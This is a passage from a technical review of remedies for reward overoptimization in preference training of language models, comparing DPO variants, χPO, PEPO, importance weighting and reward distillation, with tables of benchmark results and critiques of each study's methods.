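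A larger β would keep the policy away from the worthless rare answer. To rule out this fix, Huang and colleagues add another prompt, on which the first answer is only slightly better than the rest, so a policy with a large β gains too little from it. With n comparisons, the shortfall is at least 1/16 if β is below 1/(2 log n), and at least log 2/(16 log n) otherwise. Halving the second bound requires squaring the number of comparisons. The rare answers become rarer as n grows, which keeps the chance of the bad case above 6%.

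The original objective avoids this problem. It would evaluate a policy that bets on one rare answer using whichever reward function makes that answer worthless, so the policy that gives the safe first answer would score higher. After the exchange, the reward function is fixed before the policy is chosen, and the best policy bets on a rare answer. Adding the average of the two reward functions to the set would fix the combined loss. The average fits the data equally well and has a lower soft maximum, so minimizing the combined loss would select it. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives the first answer 83% of the time and scores 0.50.

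Huang and colleagues conclude that the combined loss is insufficient to mitigate overoptimization. They are right that it offers no guarantee, but their conclusion is too strong as a prediction about real training, because the proof needs a model with only two possible policies and a tie resolved in favor of the worse one. A language model can represent an enormous number of policies, probably including some close to the cautious average, though whether gradient training finds them is an empirical question.

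### Tests on chat models

Liu and colleagues tested the supervised loss on two models of about 7 billion parameters, using the training recipes of two released chat models. They trained a Mistral model for one epoch on UltraFeedback and a Gemma model for two epochs on a mixture of 7,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 judged the models' answers.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, with supervised loss | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, with supervised loss |
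|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, the models with the added term beat their DPO counterparts 56% and 54% of the time. The standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. In a further Gemma experiment, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 45.3% to 49.9%, but the basic coding score stayed at 54.2%.

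With the supervised loss, the preferred answers also stayed much more likely than under DPO, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence of less overoptimization. This is weak evidence, because the likelihood of preferred answers falls somewhat even as a model improves, and the loss raises that likelihood directly. Liu and colleagues do not plot quality against drift with and without the loss, which would be a better test.

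A more recent experiment found a similarly small benefit. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights for the supervised loss on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback. The best weight raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the raw win rate unchanged at 21.9%. Choosing the weight on the same benchmark biases the result upward. However, the paper proposes a competing method, which reached 28.8%, so there may have been less incentive to tune the supervised loss well.

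### Larger gains in reasoning

The strongest results come from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled 20 to 30 worked solutions to each problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired solutions that reached the correct final answer with solutions that did not. They then trained with DPO plus a supervised loss on the correct solution, divided by the solution's length. The table gives test accuracy after one round.

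| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised, on preferred solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Supervised training before DPO was not a substitute for adding the supervised loss to DPO. It made DPO's results slightly worse on GSM8K and MATH, and on GSM8K the preferred solutions lost more probability during DPO than they did without the earlier training. Supervised training alone also did worse than the combined loss, perhaps because it made incorrect solutions almost as likely as correct ones, whereas the combined loss made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Repeating the procedure with newly generated solutions brought GSM8K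 accuracy to 81.6% after four rounds, with most of the gain after the first round coming in the second and third.

These conditions suit the method well. The solutions come from the model itself, and their final answers can be checked, so most preferred solutions are worth imitating. Pang and colleagues say they do not know whether the supervised loss is necessary when the answers come from other models.

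*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) shows that the supervised loss keeps the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers higher than they would be without it. During the third round of training, they averaged −126 and −222 with the loss and −166 and −350 without it, so the gap between them was about half as large with the loss.

### DPO-Positive

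Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive penalises the policy only when the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. Its loss is

−log σ( margin − λ · max(0, −implicit reward of y_w) ).

Policy A makes the preferred answer more likely than the reference model does, so its loss remains 0.626. Policy B makes it five times less likely, so with λ = 5 and β = 0.1 its loss rises to 1.08. The policy (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) has the same loss as policy A because the preferred answer has not lost any probability, even though the uncompared answer has more than doubled in probability. The supervised loss would still favour policy A over this policy.

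In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) observed this weakness in a toy problem with four answers per prompt. DPO-Positive kept the preferred answers from losing probability but let some answers that were not compared gain it, while DPO with a supervised loss behaved as intended. The team also trained Qwen2.5 models, using UltraFeedback for those tested on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval and a reasoning dataset for those tested on GSM8K.

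| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |

With 541 IFEval prompts, the standard error is about 2 points, and each configuration had only one training run. The table therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the three. Cho and colleagues' own method scored highest in every column, by similarly small amounts. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, which limits how far the loss can fall when the policy makes that answer less likely.

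### Setting the weight

The combined loss pushes up log π(y_w) with strength β · σ(−margin) + w, where w is the weight on the supervised loss. At β = 0.1, the first term, which comes from DPO, starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows, while w stays constant. Cho and colleagues point out that the supervised loss therefore comes to dominate.

How soon this happens depends on whether the code divides the supervised loss by the answer's length. Pang and colleagues divide by length and use a weight of 1. For a 200-token answer, w is then 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial push, and the supervised push exceeds DPO's once the margin passes about 2.9. The formula in *Rethinking DPO* does not divide by length, so with a weight of 1 the supervised push starts out 20 times as strong as DPO's.

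Liu and colleagues' published value of 0.005 for η also needs careful reading. Taken literally, their formula multiplies η by β, which was 0.01 in the Mistral run, so the supervised push would be only 1% of DPO's initial push. If 0.005 is instead the whole weight on the supervised loss, the two pushes start out equal.

Even when the supervised loss is divided by length, the published weights range widely. Pang and colleagues used 1 for reasoning, Liu and colleagues used 0.2 for their maths and coding test, and the best value in *Mitigating Mismatch* was 0.03. (In that paper, a weight of 0.5 made the supervised loss about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, which implies that the supervised loss was averaged per token.) A sweep over 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 would cover this range.

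### What the term costs

The supervised loss does not keep the policy near the reference model. Cho and colleagues deliberately trained the 0.5B model for a long time, running 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. The combined loss pushed the probability of the preferred answers towards 100%, so a long run with the supervised term can end in memorisation. The policy also drifted far from its starting point, as it did with DPO, while DPO-Positive stayed much closer.

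The policy can keep changing even when the likelihood of the preferred answers is stable. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which used a length-normalised form of DPO with a supervised weight of 0.5, the preferred answers' implicit reward stayed between −0.07 and 0.05 while the margin grew by 7. Nearly all of that growth must have come from making the rejected answers less likely. The experiment had no run without the supervised term, so it does not show how much of the stability the term caused.

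DPO with a supervised loss can improve a model's general ability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that it raised one model's average on seven tests of knowledge and common sense to 3.9 points above the reference model's. Much of that gain may come from imitating good answers.

The most obvious danger is that the policy will imitate mediocre preferred answers. None of these experiments tests this directly, but the earlier example with precise, middle and vague answers shows how it could happen. DPO alone keeps pushing the probability of the precise answer towards 100%, but adding the supervised term, with β = 0.1 and w = 0.1, stops the rise at about 60%, because going higher would make the middle answer too unlikely. If the precise answer really is better, the supervised term has prevented part of the improvement.

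The same restraint helps when extrapolation makes answers worse. In Geng and colleagues' test, DPO filled the answers with bold headings, but supervised training on the same preferred answers did not. The supervised term is therefore most attractive when the preferred answers are at least as good as the model's own, as with checked solutions to maths problems. When they are weaker and only their contrast with the rejected answers is informative, it makes sense to start with w = 0, or to apply the supervised loss only to preferred answers that a judge rates at least as highly as the model's own.

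## Chi-squared penalties, ensembles and importance weights

Adding a supervised loss to DPO takes almost no extra computation, but its theoretical guarantee does not hold for models whose reward functions do not form a convex set. Researchers have also tried strengthening DPO's penalty (χPO), combining several models (PEPO), weighting the preference pairs, and replacing the raters' labels with a reward model's scores.

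### χPO and the probability ratio

Let z be the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), which says how many times more likely an answer has become since training began. DPO's implicit reward is β log z. In χPO, Huang and colleagues replace log z with z + log z, and the loss becomes

−log σ( clip[ β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l) ] ).

The clip keeps the margin between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. Pairs outside that range no longer affect training. The rest of the DPO code stays the same.

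The formula comes from a stronger penalty. The KL divergence is the average of z log z over the reference model's answers. χPO adds half the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of ½(z − 1)² over the same answers, and so solves

maximise E[r(y)] − β · E_ref[ ½(z − 1)² + z log z ].

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must leave the objective unchanged. The derivative of the bracket with respect to z is z + log z, so

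r(y) = β(z + log z) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, as in DPO. The KL term is still needed because under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some answers zero probability, and the formula does not hold for those answers. Any positive weight on log z is enough, and the size of the weight hardly affects the guarantee.

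This penalty prevents a high estimated reward alone from making an answer extremely likely. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. The ratios z average 1 over the reference model's answers, so at least one answer has a ratio of 1 or less, and its z + log z is at most 1. The value of z + log z for any other answer can be at most R/β higher, so no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β. For DPO, the same argument limits log z to R/β, so the ratio can reach e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 for χPO and about 22,000 for DPO. At β = 0.01, they are 101 and about 10⁴³.

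### Why the penalty cancels the error

Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for χPO without assuming convexity. Let ε be the root-mean-square reward error on the data and C the coverage coefficient of the trained policy. As shown earlier, the average error under that policy can be as large as √C · ε. The chi-squared part of the penalty subtracts β(C − 1)/2 from the policy's estimated value. For any positive numbers,

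√C · ε ≤ βC/2 + ε²/(2β),

so after the penalty the estimate can be too high by at most ε²/(2β) + β/2, however badly the data cover the policy. With ε and β both at 0.1, that is 0.1.

A KL penalty does not cancel the error in this way. The policy in an earlier example had a drift of only 0.08 nats but a coverage coefficient of 101. With ε and β at 0.1, its reward could be overestimated by as much as 1. The KL penalty would subtract 0.008, and the chi-squared penalty would subtract 5.

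The stronger penalty also counts against good policies that the data cover poorly, by an amount proportional to βC, where C is the policy's coverage coefficient. A large β therefore makes training too conservative, while a small one leaves too much error. With the best β, the shortfall against a target policy grows with the square root of that policy's C. But C is unknown in advance, and without it the guarantee weakens to one that grows with C itself. The proof also assumes that the reference model generated the data, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the model can represent the best policy under the new penalty.

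### χPO on the four-answer example

In the four-answer example, raters had not seen either of the two rare answers, and the fitted reward swapped their values. The table shows what χPO does with the same wrong rewards.

| β | χPO: probability of the safe first answer | χPO: probability of the worthless third answer | χPO: true score | DPO: true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.317 | 0.328 |
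| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.332 | 0.335 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.365 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.364 | 0.032 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.000 |

At β = 0.1, χPO scores 0.36 and DPO scores 0.03. Part of the difference is that χPO drifts less at the same β. DPO matches χPO's drift of 0.63 nats at β = 0.27, where it scores 0.29, still below χPO.

χPO still overoptimizes when β is small enough. Its score peaks at about 0.37 near β = 0.15 and drops below the reference model's 0.30 at about β = 0.06. DPO peaks at 0.34 and drops below the reference model at about β = 0.29. So χPO's best score is only a little better, but a developer can get β wrong by a much larger factor before the policy becomes worse than its starting point.

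The new formula also changes how strongly training pushes on each answer in a pair. DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with equal strength. In χPO, the push on each answer is proportional to 1 + z. Under policy A from the three-answer example, the preferred answer has a ratio of 1.6 and the rejected one 0.4, so the upward push is almost twice the downward one (2.6 against 1.4). The extra push works like a small supervised loss. Under policy B, which gives the uncompared answer 90% of the time, both ratios are close to zero and the pushes are nearly equal (1.2 and 1.05). The χPO loss is lower for policy A (0.572 against 0.619 at β = 0.1), whereas DPO's loss is the same for both. But χPO behaves almost exactly like DPO once both compared answers have become rare, so it is better at keeping a policy near those answers than at bringing it back.

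### The Pythia test

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and three random seeds. GPT-4o judged the summaries of 512 posts against those in the dataset. The table gives win rates with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1% | 56.5 ± 1.3% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8% | 56.1 ± 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7% | 48.0 ± 1.6% |
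| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9% | 50.6 ± 1.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5% | 52.8 ± 2.3% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2% | 51.6 ± 0.8% |

As in the four-answer example, χPO degrades far less than DPO at bad settings, but its best result is not clearly better. At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between the two methods is within sampling error. At β = 0.005, DPO's summaries become almost worthless, while χPO stays above 50%. χPO still declines after four epochs at β = 0.05, so it only partly prevents overoptimization.

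These runs mostly used a softened version of the method. The ratio z can be enormous for a whole answer, and the team found that it sometimes made training unstable, so they replaced z with a power of it, z^α, capped its size, and put a weight γ on log z. For χPO, they searched over two values each of α and γ. Of the six χPO settings in the table, only one (β = 0.05 with two epochs) appears to have used plain z + log z. They did no comparable search for DPO, so some of χPO's advantage may come from the extra tuning.

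### When another model wrote the data

χPO uses the reference model to estimate how well the data cover each answer. If other models wrote the answers, this estimate can be badly wrong. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, by Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), demonstrates the problem with three possible answers. The best answer has an average reward of 1.5, and the other two have 1. It makes up 93% of the data, so its reward is easy to estimate. When the reference model had the same probabilities as the data, χPO did better than DPO. The team then used a reference model that almost always gave one of the worse answers and gave the best answer only 0.025% of the time. χPO now failed, because it treated the best answer as poorly covered.

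The limit on the ratio explains this failure. At the experiment's β of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.5 can make an answer at most about 500 times more likely. The best answer starts at a probability of 0.025%, so it can reach only about 12%, even if the estimated rewards are exactly right.

Training on UltraFeedback usually involves the same kind of mismatch.

### PEPO: several adapters and their lowest probability

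PEPO, or pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization, is Barla and colleagues' alternative. It estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models, so it needs no estimate of who wrote the data. Training has two steps:

1. Divide the preference pairs into L separate subsets of equal size.
2. On each subset, train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen base model, with the loss −log σ(margin + λ).

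The shift λ lets each adapter fit the labels with a smaller margin. In the theory, λ depends on how often raters compared the same two answers. An answer that won three comparisons out of four counts as having won three out of six, while one that won 30 out of 40 counts as having won 30 out of 42. The language model experiments used a constant λ of 0.1, and changing it made little difference.

To answer a prompt, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any adapter gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to one:

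π_PEPO(y) ∝ min over adapters of π_adapter(y).

The full formula first multiplies each adapter's probabilities by a constant that depends on the prompt, to put the adapters' implicit rewards on a common scale. The resulting policy is optimal under the usual KL-penalised objective when each answer's reward is the lowest of the adapters' implicit rewards for that answer.

In the four-answer example, suppose one adapter has learned the true rewards and another has learned the version with the two rare answers swapped. At β = 0.1, each adapter gives a different rare answer 94% of the time and the safe first answer 6% of the time. The lower of the two adapters' probabilities is therefore 6% for the first answer and almost zero for each of the others. After rescaling, PEPO gives the first answer 99% of the time and scores 0.50, well above χPO's best score.

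If both adapters had learned the swapped rewards, taking the minimum would change nothing, and PEPO would score 0.03, like DPO. PEPO removes only errors on which the adapters disagree. Real adapters share a base model and learn from the same pool of raters, so they may well make the same mistakes. If preferred answers are slightly longer in every subset, for example, every adapter will learn to write longer answers.

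### PEPO's guarantee and the cost of sampling

Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO in the tabular setting, where there are finitely many prompts and answers and the model can give each answer any probability. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to the target's coverage coefficient, and developers do not have to know that coefficient or the source of the data. However, the number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of possible answers, which makes the bound useless for free text. The theory also requires an impractical number of adapters. With one prompt, four answers and a 5% chance of failure, it requires 21, while the experiments used between two and four.

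PEPO cannot list all of a language model's possible answers to rescale their probabilities, but it can sample from its policy by rejection. One adapter writes an answer, and PEPO accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any adapter gives that answer, divided by the probability the writing adapter gives it. In the four-answer example, PEPO accepts about 6% of answers, so each accepted answer takes about 16 attempts. The acceptance rate is lower for long answers. If two adapters' next-token distributions overlap by 99% at every position, their distributions over 200-token answers might overlap by only 13% (0.99²⁰⁰).

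The acceptance rate also fell towards zero as Llama 3.1 8B trained, and the sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts. Answering the 805 AlpacaEval prompts and judging the results took about 80 hours on one A100 GPU. A more permissive rule, which replaces the minimum with the adapters' average probability minus a small multiple of their standard deviation, cut the time to about four hours.

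Most experiments used a faster shortcut. At each position, it takes the lowest probability that any adapter gives each possible next token, then rescales these probabilities over the vocabulary. It rejects nothing, and the same evaluation takes about 1.25 hours. This version is even more cautious, because a different adapter can supply the minimum at every token. In a comparison on Llama after one epoch, rejection with the permissive rule had the best win rate, DPO was the fastest, and the token-level shortcut was in between.

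### PEPO's results

The team trained on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1 and measured win rates against each starting model, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. With three adapters for Llama and two for the 7B models, Zephyr and Mistral, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off instead of falling as DPO's did. More adapters made the 7B models worse, presumably because each adapter then had less data. PEPO also improved on DPO with Yi-34B.

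The next table compares PEPO with two other remedies, each at its own best epoch.

| Model | PEPO, token-level | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 70.7 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2% | 82.8 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 1.6% |

PEPO leads χPO by 4 to 5 points, more than the sampling error in the prompts would explain. But each method was trained with only one seed, and the competitors each ran at one fixed setting. Tuning made differences of that size in the earlier comparison of eight losses, so tuning χPO could close the gap. The supervised baseline imitated the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, to estimate the data distribution. A developer would normally imitate only the preferred answers, and might get a better result.

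Training PEPO is cheap. Each adapter adds roughly 0.5% to 1.5% to the number of parameters, and all of them share one copy of the base model. Every adapter sees only its own share of the data, so the total amount of training is about the same as for DPO. With four GPUs, one for each adapter, an epoch took 0.9 hours instead of 3.6 on one GPU. (DPO could also have used the extra GPUs.)

The larger computational burden comes after training, when generating each token requires a pass through the model with each adapter. PEPO also produces no single checkpoint, so developers cannot continue training from the result. Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last step of a training pipeline and leave a single-model version as an open problem. Fine-tuning a single model on PEPO's answers is an obvious candidate, but it would need to be tested separately for overoptimization.

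### Why DPO's built-in penalty stops working

Nguyen and colleagues start from the part of DPO's loss that acts as a penalty. When the margin βΔ is small, where Δ is again the difference between the two log-ratios, a Taylor expansion gives

DPO loss ≈ 0.693 − 0.5 βΔ + 0.125 β²Δ².

The middle term rewards a larger gap between the two answers, and the last term restrains it. If the two answers are sampled independently from the current policy, the average gradient of Δ² is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the last term then acts like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

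In offline training, the answers come from the reference model instead, so the average of Δ² is twice the variance of the log-ratio across those answers. This variance tracks the KL divergence well while the policy is still close to the reference model. But if every answer in the data loses the same amount of log-probability, the variance does not change, even though the policy may have moved far away. Policies A and B had equal losses for the same reason. The team also derives that, compared with a true variance-free restraint on each log-ratio, the squared term pushes down the probability of both answers, and does so more strongly as the forward KL grows.

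They checked this on another problem with four answers by measuring how closely the gradient of the squared term aligned with the gradient of the KL divergence. At a large β, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. As β shrank and the policy moved away from the reference model, the alignment quickly worsened, and the gradients sometimes pointed in opposing directions.

### Importance weights

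The proposed fix multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight,

w = [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] · [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

The importance weight makes an average over the reference model's answers equal to an average over the policy's own, without new sampling. The two are equal only if the reference model wrote the data and can produce every answer that the policy can. The team's proof also treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. This matters in code because the model could otherwise reduce its loss by making both answers less likely.

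The weights for whole answers vary enormously, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them at a threshold. The printed formula, max(w, threshold), must be a misprint for min(w, threshold), because the text describes an upper limit and a maximum would set a lower one. The best threshold in their tests was e, about 2.7, and they report that the ratios fall during training. The printed formula would therefore soon have given most pairs the same weight of 2.7, making the method almost identical to DPO.

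In the three-answer example, the weight is 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 under policy A and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 under policy B. A pair therefore loses influence as both its answers become rare. If each answer has lost 3 nats of log-probability, the weight is e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. The team compares the effect to early stopping. Training slows before the policy goes much further, but a small weight also shrinks the part of the update that would pull the policy back.

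### Results with importance weights

The main test is the TL;DR experiment with Llama-3.2-3B described earlier. At β = 0.01, adding a supervised loss did not prevent DPO's decline, but χPO and the weighted version of DPO avoided it. The weighted version stopped drifting at about 30 nats and had the highest average win rate at each β. At β = 0.1 it drifted further than the other methods but still scored higher, so staying close to the reference model does not fully explain its advantage.

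The drift figures are uncertain because the paper's appendix prints the k3 estimator with its ratio inverted. As printed, the estimator would measure the KL divergence plus the coverage coefficient minus one, which could be vastly larger than the KL divergence alone. The inversion may be another misprint, and it does not affect the win rates.

The team also trained models for one epoch at β = 0.05 on HH and on UltraFeedback. The last two columns below use the UltraFeedback models.

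| Method | HH, reward model as judge | HH, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance weights | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

Importance weighting beat DPO by about 3 points on HH with both judges. The AlpacaEval differences are too small to interpret, since a win rate near 6% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points. χPO had the highest AlpacaEval score and the lowest MT-Bench score, and with GPT-4 as the judge it did worse than DPO on HH. DPO's performance may not have declined much at this β and run length, in which case these methods had little to correct.

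### Reward distillation

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) propose a different change in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They first train an ordinary reward model and then train the policy to reproduce its score differences. For two answers y₁ and y₂, the loss is

[ (implicit reward of y₁ − implicit reward of y₂) − (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) ]².

This gives every pair its own finite target. If the reward model's scores for two answers differ by 0.2, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.2, whereas DPO would keep widening the margin and IPO's target would be 1. A single noisy label therefore has less influence, as long as the reward model has learned from similar pairs.

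The loss still depends only on the difference between two answers, so, like DPO, it cannot distinguish policy A from policy B on one fixed pair. Because a reward model can score any text, developers can avoid this limitation by adding pairs that no rater has compared, including answers from the current policy. They then depend on the reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar answers, as in ordinary RLHF.

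The method can train against several reward models to guard against errors in any single one. According to Barla and colleagues, experiments by Fisch's team found that such an ensemble helped against overoptimization. PEPO applies the same idea without training separate reward models.

### Choosing among the four

| Remedy | Main assumption | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | The reference model wrote the data | Almost none, apart from one or two more settings | The developers' test at 1B; mixed results in two tests by other teams |
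| PEPO | The adapters disagree where they are wrong | Several passes per generated token and no single checkpoint | The developers' tests at 7B to 34B, with one seed |
| Importance weights | The reference model wrote the data | Almost none, apart from a threshold | The developers' tests at 3B, with three seeds |
| Reward distillation | The reward model is accurate on the pairs used | Training and running one or more reward models | The developers' tests |

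χPO is the only one of the four with results here from teams other than its developers. On TL;DR, Nguyen's team confirmed that it resists the decline at a small β. On the chat benchmarks it beat DPO with a supervised loss in Barla's tests but not consistently in Nguyen's. Both teams were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune χPO well.

Which method to try first should depend on where the data came from. If the answers in the preference pairs were sampled from the reference model, the data fits the assumptions of both χPO and importance weighting. Each takes only a few lines of code, so either can go into the same sweep as DPO. If other models wrote the answers, neither method's theory applies, and PEPO is the better match as long as the model will need no further training and slower generation is acceptable. Reward distillation makes most sense for a team that already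 has a good reward model.

Any such trial should use DPO's best checkpoint from a proper sweep as the baseline, not its last one, because χPO's largest gains came at settings where DPO had already collapsed. A team that tunes β and evaluates several checkpoints per run would discard those runs anyway.

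## Comparing direct alignment with reinforcement learning at equal drift

Most of the remedies so far still train on a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning samples new ones during training. Papers often compare the two approaches using one finished model from each, but the result then depends on each run's β, learning rate and stopping point as well as on the method.

### Setting up a fair comparison

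Both methods should start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same comparisons. For reinforcement learning, the reward model should be trained only on those comparisons, because other data would add information about what raters prefer. Developers then run each method at several settings, save checkpoints throughout, and plot true quality against drift.

The table shows two invented curves that follow Gao's formula. The gains are in percentage points of win rate over the reference model.

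| Drift (nats) | Offline method | Online method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.9 | 19.2 |
| 16 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 15.3 |

The online method is better than the offline method at every level of drift. But if the offline run stops at 16 nats and the online run at 100, the offline model scores 20.0 and the online model 15.3, so comparing only the final models would rank the offline method higher.

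The height of each curve's peak is the best quality the method can reach if the right checkpoint is chosen. The drift at the peak is how far the policy has to move to reach that quality, which matters if other abilities erode along the way. The slope after the peak is how fast quality falls with further drift, when training stops too late or β is set too low. A fair comparison also needs a similar number of settings and checkpoints for both methods, since the best of thirty noisy measurements will usually look better than the best of five.

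Two policies at equal drift may have taken very different amounts of compute to train. Most of an online run's time may go to generating text, which the plot does not show. The amount of optimisation can also differ, as Gao's team found when PPO needed far more nats of drift than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. The policies may also have changed in different ways. An average drift of 20 nats could mean that every answer has changed by 20 nats, or that a tenth of them have changed by 200 and the rest not at all. One policy might have moved towards longer answers and the other towards more accurate ones. Answer length, drift per token and results on a few fixed tests should therefore accompany the plot.

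### Online and offline IPO on four datasets

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran this kind of comparison on four public datasets: the TL;DR summaries, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. They used Google's T5X models. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original labels to serve as the gold standard, then used it to relabel all the training pairs and evaluate the results.

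Both methods trained a policy with 770 million parameters using the IPO loss, so the online method here is online IPO rather than PPO. The offline policy trained on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, the team first trained a second preference model of the same size on those pairs. The policy then wrote two new answers to each prompt, this proxy model selected the better one, and the policy took an IPO step on the result.

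The team measured win rates on 2,048 training prompts against a fixed, strong policy trained online with the gold model. For both methods, quality rose and then fell as drift increased. The online method was generally better at the same drift, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

The two methods did not get equal tuning. For offline training, the team tried three learning rates, three values of β and two run lengths, and pooled the results, while the online runs used one fixed setting. Pooling should favour the offline method, because it shows the best of many runs at each drift. But the fixed setting came partly from earlier work that tuned it on summaries, and the offline sweep only tried values of β at or above the online value. The lowest, scaled to a target margin of 1, was 0.2, while the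 best IPO values in the 2025 comparison of eight losses were all 0.1 or less. A wider sweep might have raised either curve.

### Five explanations for the gap

The online policy's labels come from a model trained on the same preference pairs as the offline policy, so the gap between the two policies needs explaining. Tang and colleagues tested five hypotheses.

One possible explanation for the gap is that online training covers a wider range of answers. To test this, the team saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on them. In the original order, this reproduces the online run step by step. In random order, the same pairs were little better than the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came much closer to the online result. Shuffling hurt performance only when it was heavy. For IPO, the dataset therefore had to present the right answers at about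 the time the policy would have written them, not just contain them.

Another possible explanation is that the offline answers are too poor. To test this, the team sampled both answers in each pair from the final online policy, which was very good, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. In theory, the trained policy should have surpassed the one that generated the data, but this assumes that the generating policy can produce every possible answer. The result seems to conflict with Pan's finding that better preferred answers help most. A likely reason is that here the rejected answers were just as far from the starting model as the preferred ones and nearly as good. IPO rewards only the difference between the two, so it gave little incentive to make either more likely.

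The third hypothesis is that offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad. The offline policies did peak at about 70% accuracy, while the proxy preference models reached 70% to 90% on their training pairs, though the preference models had the advantage of reading both answers together. But accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated among offline checkpoints, and the online policies wrote the best answers even though they classified the dataset's pairs slightly worse than chance. The proxy model became less accurate as the online policy drifted, which helps to explain why online quality eventually fell.

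To test whether the contrast between two answers causes the problem, the team replaced IPO with "best-of-2", which only imitates the better answer in each pair. The online advantage disappeared on Chatbot Arena but remained on the other two datasets. With best-of-2, shuffled online pairs worked about as well as fresh samples, so the order of the data hardly mattered, although it had mattered for IPO.

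The last hypothesis is that larger policies close the gap between offline and online training. The team trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy model, using smaller batches and fewer steps to save compute. These policies reached higher peaks at a similar drift. On two of three tasks, offline training on shuffled online pairs came much closer to the online result as the policy grew. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly, and the experiment does not show whether it would catch up completely.

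Including the starting model's answers in the training pairs did help. Pairing them with answers from an online checkpoint at 800 steps worked much better than pairing answers from the 800-step and 4,000-step checkpoints, although the two answers contrasted clearly in both cases. The original dataset also did well. Its answers were close to the starting model's because the team had fine-tuned that model on them. At least one answer in each pair apparently needs to be something the starting model might write.

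### Comparisons with PPO

Two studies from 2024 tested PPO itself, but neither plots quality against drift. They therefore compare the best models each team could train, not how much quality each method gains per nat of drift.

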